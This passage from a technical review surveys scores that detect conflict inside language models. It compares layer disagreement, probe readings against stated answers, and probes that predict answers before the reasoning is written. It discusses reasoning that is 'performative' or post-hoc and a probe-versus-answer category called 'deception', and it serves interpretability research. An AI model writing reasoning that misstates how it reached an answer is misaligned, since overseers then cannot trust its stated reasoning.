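Comparing vectors avoids the logit lens and works for answers of any length. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, built such a comparison into CoCoA, a method for choosing a model's words as it writes. They average the hidden states of all the tokens in a short stretch of text, separately at each layer, and compute the cosine distance between the averages of two layers:

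distance(a, b) = 1 − cos(hₐ, h_b)

One version of the score averages the distances between neighbouring layers in the middle third of the model:

D = (1 / N) Σ distance(j, j + 1), for j from m to n − 1

Here m and n are the first and last of the N middle layers, such as layers 10 and 21 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The other version compares each middle layer with the model's last layer.

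CoCoA uses the score only where the model has more than one likely next token. It lets the model continue from each candidate for a few tokens and then picks the continuation with the highest value of

log p × (1 + α × D)

where p is the probability of the continuation and α sets the strength of the penalty. Since log p is negative, a larger D lowers the value. With α = 1, a continuation with a log p of −2.0 and a D of 0.3 gets −2.6, while one with −2.2 and 0.1 gets −2.42. CoCoA would pick the second, although the model considers it less likely.

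The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent, allow one to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of comparing longer continuations:

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
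| Ordinary decoding | 66.0 | 57.3 | 37.8 |
| Longer continuations, no penalty (α = 0) | 76.3 | 55.4 | 42.2 |
| Longer continuations, with penalty (α = 1) | 80.0 | 62.8 | 50.2 |

About 10 of the 14 points gained in truthfulness came without using layer disagreement. The penalty contributed more to the gain in the product, about 8 of 12 points, mainly because the answers became more informative. In Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, CoCoA did not improve the product over ordinary decoding.

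Using all the layers instead of layers 10 to 21 lowered the product by about 5 points. This fits the view that middle layers are the most informative, but Subbalakshmi and colleagues compared the ranges on the same test questions, so some of the advantage of layers 10 to 21 may come from choosing the range on those questions.

Subbalakshmi and colleagues also found that their combined value separated supported answers from false ones with high statistical significance. That test used the probability of the text as well as D, so it doesn't show how well D works alone.

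D could predict errors without measuring a conflict between answers. Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and only the first affects the model's answer. A layer that changes the state from (1, 10) to (−1, 10) reverses the answer, but the cosine distance is only 0.02. If the layer instead changes the state from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the answer stays the same and the distance is 0.29. Cosine distance is high for any large change of direction, including changes that concern grammar or the next word.

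### Longer paths and sharper turns

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, averaged the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at each layer. They measured how far this average moved between neighbouring layers and by what angle it turned, and divided these distances and angles by those between the first and last states. Their simpler score, CoE-R, subtracts the scaled angle from the scaled distance at each step and averages the results. A higher score should mean a more trustworthy answer.

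For anyone building a conflict score, the most useful finding is that the hidden states in Qwen2-7B-Instruct moved further between layers when the answer was correct, but changed direction less. A score that treated every kind of movement as conflict would therefore count some signs of a correct answer as conflict.

Their second score, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow whose length is the distance and whose direction is the angle. It averages the arrows and takes the length of the result. CoE-C was more stable than CoE-R. On mathematics in Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-R fell to an AUROC of 0.38, worse than guessing, while CoE-C reached 0.77. But CoE-C depends on how much the angles differ from one another, not on how large they are. If the hidden state turned 10 degrees more at every layer and the distances stayed the same, CoE-C would not change.

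Wang and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On average, CoE-C had an AUROC of 0.75 in mathematics and between 0.64 and 0.65 in reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension. Output entropy reached 0.66 in mathematics and between 0.55 and 0.59 in the other areas. The improvement is notable because their scores need no labelled answers, but a score with an AUROC of 0.64 still ranks a wrong answer above a right one in more than a third of comparisons.

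*Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, AAAI-26) defines two scores based on the cosine similarity between each layer and the last. Plotted by layer, this similarity forms a curve that ends at 1, and an algorithm finds the layer where the curve bends most sharply. The stability score is 1 minus the variance of the similarities up to the bend, and the convergence score is the average slope after it. The method averages the two scores for each token, then combines these averages into a score for the answer.

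The convergence score measures less than its name suggests. An average slope depends only on the two ends of the curve, so if s is the similarity at the bend, τ is the layer of the bend and L is the last layer, the score is

convergence = (1 − s) / (L − τ)

Two curves with the same bend get the same score, even if one rises smoothly afterwards and the other swings up and down. For a bend at layer 20 of 32, a similarity of 0.4 at that layer gives a score of 0.05, and a similarity of 0.8 gives 0.017. The hidden state further from its final direction therefore counts as more confident.

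The combined score nevertheless predicted errors fairly well in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Bu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, and 0.71 on school mathematics. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.78 on four question sets.

### Scores that depend on attention or on labels

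The ICR score (short for "information contribution to residual stream") compares a layer's attention with the update that the layer adds to a token's hidden state. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measure how strongly this update points towards the hidden state of each token in the context and turn the results into a probability distribution. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between this distribution and the layer's attention to the same tokens, using only the tokens that receive the most attention.

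A low score suggests that the update follows what the attention block brought in from the text, while a high score suggests that more of the update came from the feed-forward block, which draws on knowledge from training. The score could help show which source prevails in a context-memory conflict. However, a layer can rely on learned knowledge even when the prompt agrees with it, so a high score does not indicate a conflict.

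On HaluEval, a test set for false answers, the score from the best single layer had an AUROC of 0.77. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network on the scores from all layers, using labelled answers. Its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.84 across four data sets in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. When they replaced the attention with an even distribution over tokens, the range for Gemma fell only from 0.80–0.84 to 0.77–0.80. The network's success therefore came mostly from how widely the update spread over the tokens, and only a little from the update's mismatch with attention.

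*The Geometry of Truth* (Mir, 2025), a single-author preprint, reports the highest figure, an AUROC of 0.96 for layer-wise semantic dynamics on a mix of TruthfulQA and artificial examples. The method uses a separate language model to turn the answer into a vector. It trains two small networks to map this vector and the hidden states into a shared space, where the two should be close together for true answers and far apart for false ones. It then measures how close they are at each layer, how far the mapped hidden state moves from layer to layer, and whether it keeps moving in the same direction.

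The networks learn from labelled examples to separate true answers from false ones, so successful training should produce a large separation. Mir interprets the results as evidence that true answers follow smoother paths, but they are little evidence of whether the layers disagreed before that training. Both this method and the ICR network are supervised error detectors and should be judged against other supervised detectors.

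The next table groups the scores by whether they need labelled answers. AUROC values from different rows are not directly comparable because the models and questions differ.

| Score | Labelled answers needed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CoE-C | No | 0.64 to 0.75 (averages for four domains) |
| Stability and convergence | No | 0.72 to 0.78 (7-billion-parameter Qwen, four question sets) |
| ICR, single layer | Only to choose the layer | 0.77 (best layer, HaluEval) |
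| ICR, all layers | Yes | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Layer-wise semantic dynamics | Yes | 0.96 |

None of these numbers shows that a score measures conflict, since wrong answers can also come from ignorance.

### Why layers differ without a conflict

Early layers have not finished processing the input. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the probes of Poulis and colleagues handle "not" incorrectly at layer 7. Comparing that layer with a later one would show strong disagreement about nearly every negated sentence, including those that the model judges correctly.

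Layers also have different functions. Zhang and colleagues found that ICR scores in Qwen2.5-7B were low in the first few layers, peaked around layers 10 to 15 and fell after layer 21, a pattern that held across four data sets. In the models that Bu and colleagues studied, neighbouring layers quickly became similar and stayed so, but the similarity often dropped in the last few layers, perhaps because the model was narrowing its prediction to a particular next word. A jump in cosine distance in the last few layers can therefore be normal.

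Vector length also distorts the comparison. Hidden states tend to grow longer from layer to layer because each layer adds to the running sum. Suppose a layer adds an update of length 2 at a right angle to the existing vector. The cosine distance between the vectors before and after the update is 0.019 if the existing vector has length 10, but only 0.0008 if it has length 50. Euclidean distance is the length of the update, so it is 2 in both cases, but it rises if later layers make larger updates to match the longer vectors.

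Answers decoded from earlier layers can be misleading. Training fits a model's output layer to the last hidden state, and nothing requires earlier layers to represent an answer in the same way. When the logit lens shows a meaningless word at layer 5, that layer may contain useful information that the output layer can't decode. Layers can also produce different tokens that mean the same thing. In an example from Bu and colleagues about Puerto Rico, a late layer favoured "USA" where the last layer began "United States". A count of matching tokens would record this as a disagreement, even though both names refer to the same country.

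### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses the mismatch between earlier layers and the output layer. It adds a small translation step for each layer:

prediction at layer l = output layer applied to (Aₗ hₗ + bₗ)

Only the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ need training. For each layer, training adjusts them until the decoded probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final probabilities, averaged over a large amount of ordinary text. The text needs no labels, because the model's own output is the target. The translation can remove a constant bias, such as the one towards "True" in Llama-2-7B, and correct for dimensions that the model rotates or rescales between layers.

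The translation is only a partial remedy. It can't supply information that a layer doesn't have yet, so an early layer that hasn't combined "not" with the rest of the sentence will still give the wrong answer. The training target can also hide real conflict. If a middle layer represents "Paris" in prompts where the model goes on to answer "New York", and the training text contains many such prompts, the translation can learn to decode that state as "New York". The lens would then show agreement even though the middle layer favoured "Paris". Training the lens on text without deliberate contradictions reduces this risk. It is also sensible to report results from both lenses and to be cautious about conflict that only one shows.

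### A baseline for normal processing

Since layers always disagree to some extent, a raw score means little by itself. A better question is whether the layers disagree more than they normally do when the same model answers a similar question without difficulty. The following procedure gives a usable baseline:

1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly in several wordings and in repeated samples.
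2. Match them to the questions under study in format and negations, as before, and also in length, subject and type of answer. If the test prompts begin with a false statement, such as "The capital of France is New York", the matched prompts should begin with a true one, such as "The capital of Spain is Madrid".
3. Compute the disagreement with the last layer separately for every layer, using the same lens and the same medians for both groups.
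4. Leave out the layers that often disagree on the matched questions.
5. Subtract the average disagreement on the matched questions from the score of each question under study.

Suppose the six layers from the worked example disagree with the last layer on 50, 45, 30, 10, 5 and 2 percent of the matched questions, an average of about 24 percent. In the example, one of the six layers disagreed, which gave a score of 0.17. That is below the average of 0.24, so the score does not indicate unusually high conflict.

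Step 4 matters because subtraction alone doesn't account for where the dissent occurs. A single dissent at layer 1, which disagrees half the time, would get the same score as one at layer 6, which almost never disagrees. If we keep only layers 4 to 6, their average disagreement on the matched questions is about 6 percent. A question with its only dissent at layer 1 then scores 0 − 6 = −6 points, while one with its only dissent at layer 6 scores 33 − 6 = 27 points. We should choose the layers using one half of the matched questions and compute the average on the other half, so that chance patterns don't make the baseline look lower than it is.

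The same procedure works for cosine distances, but their scale varies from layer to layer, so it helps to divide the excess by the standard deviation on the matched questions. If a layer's distance is 0.030 and the matched questions average 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.004, the excess is 2.5 standard deviations. Unusually high and low values are both worth checking, because Wang and colleagues found longer movements for correct answers.

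The baseline can't remove the effect of difficulty, because its matched questions are chosen to be easy for the model. Bu and colleagues observed that hidden states approach their final direction more slowly when a model is uncertain, so a hard question may score above the baseline even without any contradictory information. A second comparison group helps control for difficulty. It consists of questions that the model answers with the same low confidence, but for which there is no reason to expect two competing answers. If the questions under study also score above this group, difficulty is a less likely explanation.

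### Revised answers and competing answers

An excess over both baselines does not show whether the model held two answers at once. If the leading answer changes from "Paris" to "New York", the later layers may have cancelled the trace of "Paris", so the model never held both answers at once, or they may have left it in place beside a stronger trace of "New York". Internal consistency is the same in both cases because it depends only on the leading answer at each layer.

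Xie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-7B's hidden states near the end of its reasoning. The probes judged PrOntoQA statements more accurately in the middle layers than in the later ones. They suggest that the model may reach a correct prediction and then fail to use it. As evidence, they report that attention to the question and the reasoning was strongest in the middle layers, while feed-forward blocks in later layers had the most influence on the output. But later layers also prepare the next word, which could make the truth of a statement harder to read with a linear probe even if the model never changed its answer.

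Looking for both answers in the same hidden state is more informative than comparing two layers. After the answer changes to "New York", researchers can check whether "Paris" remains more likely than other wrong answers, such as "Lyon", or whether a probe trained to identify the capital the model learned still detects "Paris". If neither method detects it, the simpler explanation is that the model revised its answer. If both do, the two answers probably coexist, although the model may no longer be using "Paris". Models trained on contradictory facts allow a firmer test, because researchers know that both answers were in the training data.

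## Comparing internal readings with the answer given

A conflict score can also compare an internal reading with the model's answer. This comparison matters most to users, who see the answer but not the reading. If a truth probe gives an answer a very low probability of being true, that could be a useful warning. But the probe may be wrong, as in any comparison of probes, and the output probabilities depend heavily on how the answer is requested.

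### Queries and probes in GPT2-XL and GPT-J

Liu and colleagues carried out the founding study in 2023 on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They used three data sets: BoolQ, CREAK (true and false factual claims written by crowdworkers) and SciQ (science exam questions). For BoolQ and CREAK, they compared the probabilities each model gave to "true" and "false". For SciQ, they compared the correct answer with one wrong answer.

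Their probe reads the last layer's hidden state after the question and a candidate answer, and estimates the chance that the answer is correct. They then rescaled the readings of the two candidates, r(a) and r(b), to sum to 1:

p(a) = r(a) / (r(a) + r(b))

Dividing each reading by the sum of the two turns 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.75 and 0.25. It also turns 0.06 and 0.02 into 0.75 and 0.25, although the probe's readings were low for both answers. Anyone who computes a conflict score this way should therefore keep the original readings too.

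They also built an ensemble, a weighted average of the query and probe probabilities, and chose the weight using 500 validation questions per data set. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

| Data set | Model | Query | Probe | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | No gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
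| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | No gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was more accurate every time, but that doesn't show that the model "knew" the answers it got wrong. Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a probe can do better than a query:

- Confabulation: the query is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain.
- "Deception": the query is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They take the word from earlier papers and make no claim about intent.
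- Heterogeneity: the probe and the query do well on different questions, and the probe does well on more of them.

Only "deception" involves the confident opposition that a conflict score should detect. But a score can't identify it without the correct answers, as some invented readings show. Both columns of probabilities refer to the answer the model gives.

| Case | Query | Probe | Is the answer correct? | Absolute difference | Conflict mass |
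|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.95 | 0.5 | No | 0.45 | 0 |
| Heterogeneity (query does better) | 0.95 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.45 | 0 |
| "Deception" | 0.95 | 0.05 | No | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Probe error | 0.95 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The last two rows have the same readings and differ only in whether the probe or the answer is right. A high score therefore can't show whether the model answered wrongly despite a correct internal reading or the probe failed on a question the model answered correctly.

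### Why calibration explains much of the gap

In BoolQ and SciQ, Liu and colleagues rarely found the probe and the query confidently giving opposite answers. In most disagreements, the probe or the query was uncertain, and the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three data sets, while its queries were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two.

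Calibration could explain a gap in accuracy, even though it concerns confidence rather than accuracy. Suppose the query and the probe choose different answers on 200 of 1,000 two-choice questions. The query gives its answers a probability of 0.9, while the probe gives the opposite answers only 0.6. If the probe's confidence is accurate, it is right on 120 of the 200 questions and the query is right on the other 80. The probe's overall accuracy is then 4 points higher, close to GPT-J's gap of 4.5 points on SciQ, although the probe was not confident about any of these 200 answers. The conflict mass for each of these questions is only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

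CREAK was the exception, with a significant number of "deception" cases. It also had many probe errors, and the queries were right only about half the time, no better than chance. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and think better prompts probably exist, especially for CREAK. The confident disagreements on CREAK may therefore come largely from a prompt that failed to elicit the model's answer.

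The comparison also favours the probe, which learns from many labelled examples while the query uses none. To see how much this mattered, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs and queried it again. The fine-tuned model's answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ.

### When the model always answers "yes"

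A model can appear to contradict its internal readings because its output has a constant bias. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3 models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single change of meaning made the other half invalid. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "YES" every time.

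A linear probe on the same model separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on kinds of argument that it had not seen in training. This looks like severe conflict, since the probe contradicts the answer on about half the questions. But Villuri and colleagues also examined the margin, the difference between the model's raw output scores for the two answers:

m = score(YES) − score(NO)

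The function σ turns this margin into the probability of "YES" relative to "NO". The margin alone had an AUROC of 0.887, so the output contained most of the information that the probe found. Valid conclusions usually got higher margins than invalid ones, but every margin was above 0, so the model always chose "YES".

Moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Villuri and colleagues chose the threshold on 29 argument structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each structure. In larger models, the threshold needed little or no correction.

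| Qwen3 model | Accuracy when forced to choose (percent) | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Accuracy with fitted threshold (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 50.0 | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0 |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.3 | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7 |
| 8 billion parameters | 94.3 | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2 |

The choice of threshold can determine whether a conflict score is large or zero. Suppose an invalid conclusion has a margin of 2.3, which gives "YES" a probability of 0.91, while the probe gives the conclusion a 0.1 chance of being valid. The conflict mass is 0.82 × 0.8 = 0.66. Subtracting a threshold of 2.93 from the margin lowers the probability of "YES" to 0.35. The output and the probe then both favour "NO", so the conflict mass is 0.

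The correction needs no labelled examples if roughly half the right answers are "YES". Subtracting the median margin worked as well as the fitted threshold, and Xie and colleagues used a similar correction for individual layers. But the threshold doesn't transfer well between prompts. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy fell steadily as the typical margin moved away from 0 (a rank correlation of −0.93). Four worked examples in the prompt removed nearly all of the smallest model's bias and raised its accuracy to about 82 percent. A researcher should therefore estimate the correction separately for each prompt format.

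Two other output failures need different treatment. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with the letters A and B, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03 in one ordering. Its ranking was almost completely reversed, which no change of threshold can fix. When the 8-billion-parameter model could write freely, 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Because a missing answer does not oppose the internal reading, these responses should not get a conflict score.

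The probes' small remaining advantage may partly reflect real opposition between the internal reading and the answer. The probe gave the correct verdict on 63.4 percent of the 82 questions that the 4-billion-parameter model answered incorrectly. But it doesn't measure deduction alone. In the smallest model, a probe had an AUROC of 0.817 even when the prompt contained the conclusion without its premises, because some of the altered conclusions are implausible on their own. The study covers artificial tasks and models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the threshold may explain less of the gap on other tasks or in larger models.

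### Facts that a model ranks correctly but doesn't produce

Factual questions seem to leave a larger gap. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by comparing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

K is 1 when every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The scores can come from the output probabilities or from a probe. If the probe gives a higher average K than any output-based score, the difference is called hidden knowledge.

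They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the true answer if it was missing, and had another language model judge which were correct. The output scores were the probability of generating an answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct.

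The probe gave a higher K for every combination of model and question type, on average 40 percent higher in relative terms than the best output score. The gap was 57 percent in Gemma but only 14 percent in Llama. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. When the test also required that the model had produced no other wording of the correct answer and gave the true one a probability below 0.01, the share fell to 7.2 percent.

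A changed threshold can't explain this gap, because it would shift the scores of all answers to a question by the same amount, leaving their order and therefore K unchanged. But the probe had an advantage over the output scores because it was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types. The fine-tuning test of Liu and colleagues would show how much of the gap is due to this training. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy only modestly, from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for choosing the answer with the highest output probability.

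K shouldn't be used as a conflict score, because a ranking can be perfect even when the probabilities are far from accurate. Gekhman and colleagues give the example of asking Gemma who makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
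| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above the others, so its K is 1. But it scores every candidate below 0.5, and gives "Volvo" only 0.080. Comparing the probe with the probability of "True" gives a conflict mass of 0.84 for the wrong answer "BMW" and 0.72 for the correct answer "Volvo". The probe is useful for ranking answers, but its raw readings would make the model appear strongly conflicted about a correct one.

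A similar problem affects the search for the correct answer in hidden states. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) examined questions for which a model's output didn't favour the first token of the correct answer. It counted such a failure as "readable" if that token scored higher in a middle layer than all the wrong answers it was compared with, which were up to eight answers to similar questions. With eight wrong answers, guessing would succeed about 11 percent of the time.

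In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a trained probe classed 27 to 31 percent of the failures as readable, compared with 10 to 15 percent for a control probe trained on random labels. The logit lens and a version of the tuned lens often gave higher figures, but all three methods agreed on only 10 to 16 percent of the failures. The evidence for decodable answers is good, but which questions appear to have them depends largely on the method.

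Readable answers were not close to being chosen. Ruscio and Thompson edited the final hidden state to support the correct first token as strongly as it typically does in successful answers. The model then chose that token in 83 to 92 percent of all failures, but failures with readable answers were no easier to repair than the others. Only 31 to 38 percent of the complete answers were correct after the edit. Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating readability as belief. An answer can also beat eight wrong candidates without high confidence, so a readable answer may have little probability and create hardly any conflict.

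Larger models also fail to retrieve facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encode 95 to 98 percent of the facts tested but fail to recall 26 to 34 percent directly. Reasoning before answering reduces the failures to 11 or 12 percent. A recall failure isn't evidence of two opposing answers, because it doesn't show that the stored fact and the wrong answer are both strongly active at once.

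A pilot experiment posted on a forum in August 2026 scored conflict by how active words were in a model's internal "workspace" when they were missing from its answer. It used only one 14-billion-parameter model, one run per condition and about $14 of computing. Harmless questions about China produced a signal 89 percent as strong as questions where the model was likely to hide something, so the score mostly tracked the topic.

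### Answers that appear before the written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so an internal reading can be compared with both the text so far and the final answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) would eventually choose. An ordinary linear probe on a single token did little better than chance, so they used an attention probe, which learns which of the tokens so far to give the most weight.

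The paper compared the probe with two other methods at each stage of the reasoning. One cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. The other gave the text so far to a second language model, which reported the answer reached in the text, or "N/A" if there was none.

On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that relies mainly on recall, the probe could often identify the final answer long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the probe and the text reader improved at a more similar pace. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the rates at which the two became more accurate. A value near 0 means they improved at about the same rate.

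| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90 percent from start to finish. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model continues to deliberate in writing after its answer has become clear internally. Stopping the model as soon as the probe reached 95 percent confidence kept 97 percent of the original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68 percent fewer tokens.

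A probe can favour an answer before the model states one, and this difference in timing is not a contradiction. The probe predicts the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct, so a successful probe must eventually agree with the output. If the probe gives option B 0.95 while the model is still discussing all four options, there is no stated answer to conflict with B. A score should treat the text's "N/A" as a missing reading, and count a conflict only if the model commits to another option in the text while the probe still favours B.

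Text that expresses doubt while the probe remains confident is a weaker sign of a mismatch. Backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisations appeared in 2.0 percent of DeepSeek-R1's steps in the 215 confident responses, compared with 4.5 percent in the other responses, so expressions of doubt tend to appear where the internal reading is less certain. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between changes in the text and changes in the probe, so a conflict score can't depend on one following the other within a fixed number of steps.

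Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found early answers in smaller models too. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four two-choice tasks. They applied a linear probe to the last token before the reasoning began. It worked where the ordinary probes of Boppana and colleagues had failed, perhaps because it always read the same point in the prompt.

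| Task | AUROC for predicting the final answer |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 |

The probe was least accurate on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most of the models substantially. For example, it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 percent. An early reading that differs from the final answer may therefore mean only that the model reached that answer through later reasoning.

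Cox and colleagues also tested whether the direction found by the probe affects the answer. Adding it to the hidden states while the model wrote its reasoning changed the answers more often than adding random directions of the same length. In one case, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and then gave the answer that followed from that claim. This is good evidence that the direction influences answers. But because the steering continued throughout the reasoning, the experiment doesn't show that the state before the reasoning had already fixed the answer.

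Another of their tests shows that an early answer can still change. They replaced the reasoning with text containing a mistake that supported the opposite answer. On the anachronism task, this changed more than half of the answers in every model, although the early probes were almost perfect. A score that compares the early reading with the final answer would be high in these cases, but the model may have changed its answer after reading the misleading text.

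A second reading just before the final answer would help show whether the model has revised its answer. Suppose a probe scores B highest before the reasoning, but the model answers C. If a probe trained for the later position scores C highest, the model has probably revised its answer. If it also scores B highest, the internal reading and the output are opposed. The later probe should be trained to detect truth or the earlier answer, because one trained to predict the final answer is likely to score C highest either way.

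### Stated confidence and shifts in entropy

Two measures from Qi and Lerman avoid the need for a probe. They call them indicators of internal uncertainty, but both rely on output probabilities rather than hidden states. The first, the calibration gap, compares the confidence that a model states with the certainty implied by its probabilities for the seven points of the agreement scale:

CG = C − (1 − H)

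The gap between a model's stated confidence and its probabilities is C − (1 − H), where C is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and H is the normalised entropy. If a model states a confidence of 0.9 and has a normalised entropy of 0.4, the gap is 0.9 − (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. A positive gap means the model states more confidence than its probabilities support, and a negative gap means it states less.

The gap can miss an outright contradiction. An even split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" gives an H of only about 0.36, which the formula converts to 64 percent certainty. If the model also states a confidence of 0.64, the gap is 0.

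The second measure is the size of the change in entropy after the model sees evidence against its first rating:

|ΔH| = |H₁ − H₀|

H₀ is the entropy before the evidence and H₁ the entropy after it. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 and a fall from 0.7 to 0.4 both give 0.3, so the measure doesn't show whether the evidence made the model more certain or less certain. It can also be 0 when the model reverses its view. For example, if "agree" has a probability of 0.9 and "disagree" 0.1, and the evidence swaps them, the entropy stays the same.

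To test whether either measure was related to persuasion, Qi and Lerman varied the source of the opposing evidence from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and its quality from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial, with four levels of each. They scored persuasion by dividing the change in rating by the product of the two levels. For example, a three-point shift towards the opposing view, with a level 3 source and level 2 evidence, scores 3 / (3 × 2) = 0.5. The table shows how each measure correlates with the size of this score.

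| Model | Calibration gap | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.18 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.19 |

Each measure had a statistically significant correlation in only one model. Qi and Lerman suggest that poorly calibrated confidence matters more in Qwen and changes in uncertainty matter more in Llama. That is possible, but the two correlations for Qwen are too close to show a clear difference between the measures. The 192 combinations of claim, source and evidence also come from only 12 claims, so they provide less independent evidence than 192 separate claims would.

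## Testing the scores on conflicts that are known to exist

A high score on an ordinary question is hard to interpret because nobody knows whether the model had a conflict. Researchers can test a score by creating a conflict and checking whether the score rises. They can contradict a fact the model has learned, train a model on contradictory claims, or implant a false belief in a model that has already learned the true one.

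All these methods control the model's input, but not how the model processes it. After reading "The capital of France is New York", a model might ignore the sentence or stop representing "Paris". In either case there would be no internal conflict, and a low score would be correct. One low score on a planted conflict is therefore weak evidence against the scoring method. But if several hundred planted conflicts score no higher on average than matched questions without a conflict, the method probably doesn't measure conflict.

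### Contradicting something the model has learned

Before giving a model evidence that contradicts its answer, a researcher has to find out what it answers without any evidence. Zhao and colleagues, whose probes could tell contradicting from supporting evidence in Llama3-8B, did this for every question. They repeated the experiment with Llama2-7B on three question sets, and the signal again peaked around layers 13 and 14. No question appeared in both the training and the test data, and they trained each probe 20 times, so neither memorised questions nor a lucky run explains the peak. In a follow-up, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) found that the signal in Gemma2-9B similarly rose towards the middle layers and then declined.

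Such probes show how much a conflict score could detect, though they aren't conflict scores themselves. If a trained probe reaches 90 percent accuracy at layer 14, and a conflict score computed from the same hidden states has an AUROC near 0.5, the score is missing information that the hidden states contain.

A passage in the prompt can contradict a model's memorised answer whether or not it changes the answer the model gives. In the follow-up, three models gave their memorised answer to only 22 to 27 percent of the contradicted questions in the main test set. A probe trained to tell contradicted prompts from supported ones detects the conflict in the input, while a probe trained to predict which answer the model will give detects the outcome. In layers 20 to 30 of Llama3-8B, the hidden-state values were more unevenly distributed when the model followed the passage than when it kept its own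 answer. A score that depends on these layers could therefore differ between two equally contradictory prompts.

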